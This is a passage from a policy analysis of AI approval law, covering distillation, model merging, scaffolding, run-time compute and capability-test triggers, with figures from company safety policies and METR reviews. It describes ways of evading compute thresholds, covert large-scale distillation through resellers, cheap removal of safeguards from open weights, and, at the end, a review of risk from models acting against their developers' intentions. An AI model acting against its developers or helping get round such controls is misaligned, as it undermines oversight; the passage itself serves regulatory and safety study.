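### Repairing the count

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold in proportion to the compute saved. For a distilled model they would divide it by ten, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the student's compute by ten. For an expanded model, they propose 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The general formula is:

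adjusted compute = actual compute ÷ (1 − saving)

A saving of 60% multiplies the count by 2.5, and a saving of 76% multiplies it by about 4.2. The law would have to fix the saving in advance, but measured savings vary with the method, the size of the model and the skill in question. For expansion alone, the reported range of savings would put the American threshold between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25.

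The tenfold factor has a worse problem. If any use of a teacher lowers the threshold, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP could fall under the European rules by training it on a thousand examples from another model. Most developers now train on some text that models wrote, so the lower threshold would soon apply to everyone. It might be simpler to lower the threshold openly for all models.

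Counting the parents' compute is more principled, but when models are merged, a plain sum can count the same training several times. Two fine-tuned copies of a model that took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would together come to more than 1.44 × 10^26, although the original model was trained only once. Merging ten checkpoints of one run would multiply its total by nearly ten. A sensible rule would count each training run once, even if several parents descend from it. If each of the two fine-tunes had used 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total would then be 7.4 × 10^25.

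The same rule could also count the compute used to train teachers, but that would make it very broad. A small phone assistant distilled from a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the American threshold because of its teacher's compute alone. Yet it might be incapable of anything dangerous, since a small student can hold only part of the teacher's knowledge. As with the one-third rule, an outside developer often wouldn't know how much compute it had to count.

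Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal avoids the arithmetic by covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would stop a developer from training a powerful teacher, never selling it, and marketing a student below the threshold. They thought enforcement would be manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP. But a team of six developed Orca, as they also note, and techniques that so small a team can use will spread beyond those organisations.

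A rule requiring approval for any student of a covered teacher would still miss the model DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 is below both thresholds. The rule would also need a minimum amount of distillation, or it would cover every model trained on a few ChatGPT answers from the web. Any minimum high enough to exclude those models would probably also exclude the model in *s1*, which was trained on 1,000 examples. The teacher's identity is therefore a better reason to test a student than to require approval. A developer could declare its main teachers, test any student of a covered teacher, and apply for approval only if the tests found something serious.

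### New York's deleted clause

New York briefly had a rule of this kind. The original RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The definition also covered a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

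The definition was narrow. It required a smaller student with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which excluded a student as large as its teacher and one that copied only the teacher's skill in biology. It covered supervised learning, so it was unclear whether it applied when the teacher only scored the student's attempts. The teacher had to qualify under the compute rule, so a student's own student was not covered. Cheap fine-tunes like the one in *s1* were not covered either, because the compute cost meant the cost of the final training run.

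The clause also would not have bound most companies that distil, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A start-up could have spent $6 million distilling the best model in the world without having any duties under the act.

On 27 March 2026, about three months after signing the act, the governor signed amendments to it. These removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Her memorandum of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), had made only a general complaint about broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The distillation clause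 seems to have been removed because California had none, rather than because anyone had shown that it would fail.

The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A teacher model used in distillation doesn't easily fit that description, because the student learns from its answers and need not contain any of its weights. The text also limits frontier developers to those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This exempts a hobbyist who merges two large open models, but also a well-funded company that does the same.

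The amendments also dropped a less noticed provision on reuse. The original act required a large developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This put a duty on the developer of the teacher model, who is often the only one an authority can find.

### Distillation without consent

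In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in research. They object to how the companies got access and how much they took, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of requests since late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies hid behind resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among developers, switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and collected the models' step-by-step reasoning.

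The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data. The same objection applies to compute totals. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 10 billion tokens of answers from American models, the standard formula would add about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to a total of 3.3 × 10^24. That is less than a thousandth of the total, so an inspector reading the compute records would see nothing unusual.

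The agencies published specific claims but not the logs behind them, and some details are hard to reconcile. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, months after the first R1 and V3. The agencies may mean later versions with the same names, or the dates may be wrong.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies everywhere use, and added that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The reported statement doesn't address the resellers. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry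 attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

The ministry is right that the technique is standard. Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competitors, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A company that ignores these terms may be in breach of contract, but it hasn't skipped a legally required approval. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

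People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the matter by training the same model with and without the American data. DeepSeek's comparison on the Qwen model does show that learning from a good teacher can improve a model more than a long course of reinforcement learning, at least for a student of that size.

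### Whom an approval duty could bind

The easiest case is a developer that distils its own models, because it controls both teacher and student, keeps the records, and can't claim ignorance. If the law required approval before the teacher's first internal use, the authority would know about the teacher even if the developer never sold it. If the law covered only public release, the authority would have to ask the developer about the student's teachers and rely on the answer.

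A foreign developer that distils without permission is much harder to regulate. An American authority can't withhold approval for a training run in Hangzhou. It could require approval before anyone offers the student model in the United States, but people can download open weights from abroad without going through a seller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that people can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The duty would then fall on the platforms that host such models or the companies that use them, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They could report which model they had downloaded, but would have no way of knowing which models it was distilled from.

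The danger may be greatest in these cases. The House committees cite an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The agencies list Z.AI among the companies that distilled American models, but neither document shows how much of the skill came from distillation. Anyone can now download the weights, and the committees estimate that removing the safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars.

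An authority can certainly reach the teacher's developer. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for every student that strangers train in breach of its terms, but an authority could attach conditions when it approves a teacher for release through an interface. These could include checking who large customers are, keeping logs, hiding the raw reasoning, and measuring how much a student gains from a given number of answers. The agencies already recommend some of this as voluntary practice. They ask American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky as a legal condition, because an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Lawmakers from both parties have proposed federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson,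 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Such conditions can limit a campaign of millions of requests, but they would do little about one of 5,000, which looks like an ordinary week's use at a busy software company. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model.

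Distillation also makes a release through an interface harder to reverse, because cutting off access to the teacher model does not affect student models already trained on its outputs. If the teacher has a capability that an authority would not want outsiders to copy, approval has to come before outsiders can query it.

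## Tools, scaffolding and extra computing at run time

Distillation and merging produce new weights, which an authority could ask to examine. But a system can also become much more capable without new weights if someone gives the model better tools, a memory, more time or more attempts.

### How the same weights do more

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs surrounding software, called scaffolding, to act. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A browser can supply facts missing from the training data, and a code interpreter lets the model test the programs it writes. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolding also provides memory by saving notes or summaries and bringing them back later.

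Extra computing helps in other ways. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a larger budget of tokens gives it more room to plan, check and start again. An operator can also run many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a test and much harder when it is medical advice. Teams of agents combine these methods, with one copy of the model dividing up a job and other copies doing the parts or checking the results.

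### One game with and without help

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the same model in two setups. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. In the other, which uses OpenAI's own features, the model's hidden reasoning also carries over, and the software condenses long histories.

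| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot when the model had only its notes, but with the better memory there was almost no room left to improve. At maximum effort, the setup with better memory cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard one, so a large gain in ability doesn't always need more computing.

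In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For the maze, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize described such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An authority that had approved the model based on its low-effort score of 17.5% would have learned very little about how the model performs with these tools.

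### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare such improvements with the effect of more training, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with the help of a tool or scaffold. If an unaided model would need C′ FLOP of training to reach that score, then:

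compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one example, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions chose one. This beat a version of GPT-3 trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Run-time computing, compared with before |
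|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | About the same |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that explores and revises its attempts (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The measure is also undefined for many agents, because no amount of extra training lets a model browse the web without a browser.

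These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Pistillo and Villalobos reported a similar trade-off in January 2025, also from older experiments. They found that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at run time could replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, early reasoning models gained about as much on three science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining.

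### Measurements on newer models

More recent studies mostly measure the gain without converting it into training compute. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave models different token budgets for the same hacking tasks. It measured the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

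The effect depends on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a controlled study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, using much larger compute budgets than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
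| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and gains differed greatly between models. Gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench started with a small budget and still barely improved, so some tasks seem to benefit little from letting models work longer.

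On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the model's score by 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't. Hackers often find out immediately whether an attempt has worked.

Ordinary customers can get some of these gains by changing a setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of reasoning effort. Its score on the firm's general index rose from 58 at the lowest level to 66 at the highest, while its output grew elevenfold. The previous model, Fable 5, scored 62 at maximum effort, so changing the setting raised the score by twice as much as upgrading the model did. On a later scale of the same index, GPT-6 Astra scored between 43 and 57 depending on its effort level (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

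### Why training thresholds miss the change

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the main compute thresholds in Europe and America impose no duties based on run-time computing. A developer can therefore give an approved model a better memory and twenty times the token budget without increasing the computing that counts towards those thresholds.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed converting unusually heavy run-time use into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP at run time. Raising run-time use to 10^15 FLOP would count as a hundredfold increase in training compute, to 10^26 FLOP. They describe the run-time increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

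The baseline is a bigger problem because it is the computing needed to produce a single token. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters and needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would already use about a thousand times the baseline, so the rule would add a large penalty to almost every model. Pistillo and Villalobos presumably meant multiples of an ordinary answer, but a law would have to define what an ordinary answer is.

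*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that increasing run-time compute by one order of magnitude is worth roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Using 10,000 times more run-time compute would then make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform almost like one trained with 10^27. But Ord also warns that many methods stop helping well before that point. The later results from HealthBench and FrontierMath make any single exchange rate look doubtful.

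Ord's more basic objection is that a threshold that included run-time compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold in a customer's chat and above it in a laboratory that ran them overnight. Ord suggests instead lowering the threshold to 10^24 for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Most large models would probably now fall into that category, so nearly everyone would face the lower threshold.

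Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that many companies would use this route to avoid the law, because heavy computing at run time makes every request more expensive. This is a good argument for products with millions of users, but it is weak when applied to a criminal who needs only one successful attack.

### Test results depend on the setup

A capability test can detect these gains only if testers use the tools and budget that make them possible. AISI acknowledges that its usual 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the limit partly because, without it, models succeed so often that nobody can calculate how long a task they can manage.

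Longer tasks also need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that work that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A test that stops at 2.5 million tokens therefore can't show that a model is incapable of an attack that would take a person a week. Even an unlimited budget wouldn't remove the other limits of capability tests, but an approval should at least state the tools, memory and number of tokens used in the test.

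### Which change should need approval

An approval law could respond to changes around the model in several ways.

| Event | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| First connection to a class of tools | A new browser, code interpreter or laboratory robot | Tools the model builds once it can run code |
| Run-time budget above a set level | Longer reasoning, more attempts and larger teams | Better scaffolds that need fewer tokens |
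| New access permission | Entry to payment systems, private data or the company's source code | Greater ability within existing permissions |
| Use of a new model and scaffold together | The whole combination | Little, if the definition is broad, but updates could need approval constantly |

A rule about tools works best for equipment whose danger is obvious. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 project that connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot, which let the model plan and carry out chemical experiments. An authority could reasonably want to approve such a connection for a stronger model. But code execution is already an ordinary feature, and a model that can run code can write many other tools for itself, as Astra did in the maze.

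A budget rule has no natural threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks. Users could also divide a job among several accounts to stay under the limit. The rule would also have missed the ARC-AGI-3 results, since the better scaffold cost less to run.

Permissions directly affect the harm a system can do, and as with internal use, inspectors can check the record of changes. But a permission rule would not require approval when a model became better at hacking through a system it could already reach.

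In system-level approval, an authority would examine the model together with its tools, memory and permissions, whereas in model-level approval it would examine the weights and try to anticipate what others will build around them. China's filing system is closer to system-level approval because it covers public services. System-level approval is difficult because developers revise scaffolds even more often than models. For a developer's own products, an authority could approve a model for stated limits, such as 50 million tokens per task with browsing and code execution but no laboratory equipment. The developer could then improve the scaffold freely within those limits, provided that the authority had tested the model with a strong scaffold.

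Even system-level approval requires deciding where the system ends. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and set patient alarms. An update that is harmless in itself could shift the first system's scores and make the others less reliable, even though nobody had changed them. Teams of agents from different companies could fail in the same way, even if each agent had its own approval.

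### Agentic additions under the EU AI Act

CERRE shows that the same addition can have different legal effects in different systems. The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. (EU lawmakers have agreed to delay these rules until late 2027 or 2028.) If the company behind the ranking software later gives it external tools and more autonomy, the change may be large enough to require a new assessment.

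Suppose a company adds the same abilities to a general-purpose assistant. Nobody has assessed the assistant for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline to compare the change with. Once connected to an employer's systems, it might start sorting job applicants as part of a broader task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes responsible for the system, but CERRE doubts that this works when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

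CERRE wants the European Commission's AI Office to issue guidance on these cases but doesn't propose an answer. An approval law could provide the missing baseline by requiring the authority to record which tools and permissions it examined. The law would still have to specify who needs approval when the developer supplies the assistant and the employer connects it to the personnel files.

### Scaffolds built by outsiders

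Most scaffolds come from people who had nothing to do with training the model, and many appear after its release. The developer can't seek approval for software that doesn't exist yet, and it may not know about the software later either. CERRE notes that even a provider with few customers can have little idea how they integrate its system. Operators can also improve a model's performance without any technical sophistication by raising its token budget. AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%.

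Developers can respond by testing the model as if a capable outsider already had it. Davidson and colleagues recommended using the best available tools and scaffolds, treating the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, and adding a safety margin. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and treated the model as over the threshold if it passed half the tasks. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have moved in this direction by requiring developers to consider their models combined with other software before release.

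Choosing the margin is difficult. AISI's increase in task length from 2 to 14 hours came from a larger token budget alone, so a margin of 20% or 30% would be far too small for hacking. A margin based on last year's model may also be too small, because AISI found that newer models usually gain more from extra computing. But a very large margin would hold back many models that nobody could make dangerous. Testing at several budgets would help, because a score that has stopped rising as the budget grows needs less margin than one that is still rising.

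The other response is to regulate the deployed system. If outsiders reach the model through an interface, their scaffolds must send requests to the company that runs it. That company can limit tokens, restrict how many copies a customer runs at once, and cut off suspicious accounts, whoever wrote the scaffold. An authority could make such controls a condition of approval without approving thousands of scaffolds individually.

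Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models at run time and judged that commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. But this judgment assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. None of the methods was adequate against a government that ran a model itself and wanted to evade control. Watching individual requests also intrudes on customers' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

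These controls do little once someone runs downloaded weights on their own computers. The user still has to pay for the extra computing, which Ord thinks could make open models less dangerous if most new ability comes from expensive computing at run time. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. So before an authority approves publishing the weights, it should test the model with a much larger computing budget than most users can afford at the time.

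## Capability tests as the trigger

Compute records miss distillation, merging and better tools, so a law could instead require approval based on what a model can do. A developer would need approval once tests showed that its model had reached a capability threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended computers. The rule would apply whether the skill came from pretraining, from a thousand examples written by a stronger model, or from a merge that took no training. The leading AI companies already use similar thresholds in their safety policies, and their experience shows how such a rule might work in law.

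### From a feared harm to a decision

A threshold starts with a harm that people fear and an ability that would make it much more likely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains what the company means by "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, such a model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

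Measuring this ability directly would require attacking many real systems, so testers use substitutes, such as practice networks, old software with known flaws, and supervised searches for new flaws in current software. Each covers only part of the ability. For example, a practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a bank's network.

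Someone must then decide what result is good enough. On a scored test, the level might be success in half of all attempts. OpenAI's definition has no number and depends on what counts as "many" and "well-protected". The strongest evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the level, came from experts working with it. They found that it could discover unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's core and build working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). These are serious targets, but OpenAI still had to judge whether such results showed an ability to attack "many" systems.

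The result also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers give the model good tools, plenty of computing power and repeated attempts. They may also use a version that hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal scores the same as a failure. With weak elicitation, a dangerous model can score far below the threshold, much as Astra did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games without better memory.

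The last step is the decision, which took OpenAI several weeks. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, paused some work and slowed the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

Lawmakers would have to choose which of those two dates triggers the need for approval. If approval were required only after a developer had confirmed the ability, a company could put off applying by testing slowly. Requiring approval as soon as the developer could no longer rule the ability out would prevent this, but it would also cover some models that turn out to be harmless. For an ability as dangerous as this one, the earlier date seems better.

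### Why the law also needs a testing schedule

A developer can read its compute use from its records, but it has to test a model to learn whether the model has a new ability. A law that required approval after a worrying test result, but left the testing to the developer, would reward developers that didn't test.

The law therefore needs a second rule for when to test, which must be based on things a developer can observe without testing, such as the date, the compute used, a new set of tools or a planned release. Such a rule has some of the same weaknesses as the other triggers. For example, a schedule based only on training compute would never require a test of a merged model.

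The law also can't require approval before a model crosses the capability threshold, since the model may gain a dangerous skill in the middle of a training run, before the developer knows. The law can only restrict what the developer does after learning the test result, for instance by forbidding it to use the model outside containment until the authority agrees.

### How companies schedule their tests

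Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and also every three months. Doubling both training compute and the efficiency of the training methods raises effective compute fourfold. The three-month rule was meant to detect improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which may need very little compute.

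The policy combined this schedule with a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still at most a sixth of the danger level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be below that level.

Anthropic found this difficult to carry out. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests in the first year finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. Some tests still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

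In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments to six months to avoid rushed testing. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, as shown by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The May 2025 version let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds.

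Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its deployed models together, and it planned to issue one every three to six months. The first two came out in February and August. It can also publish an update between reports if an individual model changes the risk assessment. The reports are closer to a periodic inspection of the company than to a test that a new model must pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also came to see periodic company-wide assessment as more promising than assessment tied to a release. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", which a schedule based on releases would have missed.

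OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with multiples of effective compute and later dropped them.

| Company | First testing rule | Later testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | Periodic reports on all models, with updates in between (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every rise of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Before a frontier release, and after significant changes in ability or deployment (April 2025) |
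| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Repeated tests with an early alert level (September 2025) |

Because the multiples differ, a tenfold increase in effective compute would trigger about three rounds of tests under OpenAI's original rule and one under each of the other two companies' compute rules.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers more kinds of change than a compute rule can. It covers powerful agents that only the company's staff use, new features that make earlier assessments out of date, and small updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. But a developer can't know that a small update has brought such a gain until it has run some tests. OpenAI is now replacing the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

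Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to what a law would need. Its alert level is meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous ability before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert level, but it sets both the testing schedule and the alert level itself.

An authority would have to fix the thresholds too, because a company that can edit its own threshold could raise it just as its models approach it. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. One clarified the threshold for AI research and another revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons. The research threshold concerned AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and readers had asked whether this meant faster growth in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic sensibly clarified that it meant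 faster growth in capabilities.

### How far ability can grow between tests

The right interval depends on how fast models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Over t months, it therefore grows by a factor of:

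growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The best public models could then complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, models would reach it in about two months at the current rate.

| Time between tests | Growth in task length | Next result, starting from 27 hours | Alert level needed to protect a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 22 hours |
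| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours | 4 hours |

A developer that tested every six months would discover the crossing four months late, when its model could already do 86-hour tasks. If it tested every three months, it would discover the crossing one month late.

In March 2025, METR estimated that task length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. The same growth now takes about three months. Anthropic's 2024 decision to double its testing interval was easier to defend then than it would be today.

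The formula is only a rough guide to danger. A model that can do tasks three times as long isn't three times as dangerous, and progress in software may differ from progress in biology. The trend also follows the best models from several companies, while a single developer's models may barely improve for weeks and then jump after a successful round of reinforcement learning.

The pace of progress may change before the next test. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, task length would grow tenfold in six months.

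Reviewing the results takes time as well. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date, long enough for task length to double. If an authority took two months to decide, as Beijing's officials do on average, a three-month testing interval would become a five-month gap, in which task length would grow by a factor of 2.6.

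### When tests can no longer rule danger out

Most capability tests work best at showing that a model is safe. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, it almost certainly can't do the hard version. The developer learns much less if the model passes, because many harmless models might pass too. A test becomes saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. The developer then loses its main evidence that a model is below the threshold.

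Anthropic has reached this point with AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research work. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests of automated research were saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

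METR has reviewed this part of Anthropic's reports twice. The first, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

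For a law, the second half of that finding matters more. If approval had been tied to the early warning threshold, Anthropic might have needed permission in July, and two well-informed organisations could not agree on whether it did. Better access didn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

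An authority could respond by using harder tests, but the results would depend on which ones it chose. By June 2026, agents could complete some tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, that would take people weeks. The agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Five months later, the best public models had a time horizon of at most 27 hours on METR's broader set of tasks. These results are compatible, since models can be unusually good at one kind of long task. But a law with a threshold of "tasks that take a person one week" would have to name the tasks, because the same model could be above the threshold on some tasks and below it on others.

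METR's October review of a different part of the August report shows how much can depend on such tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

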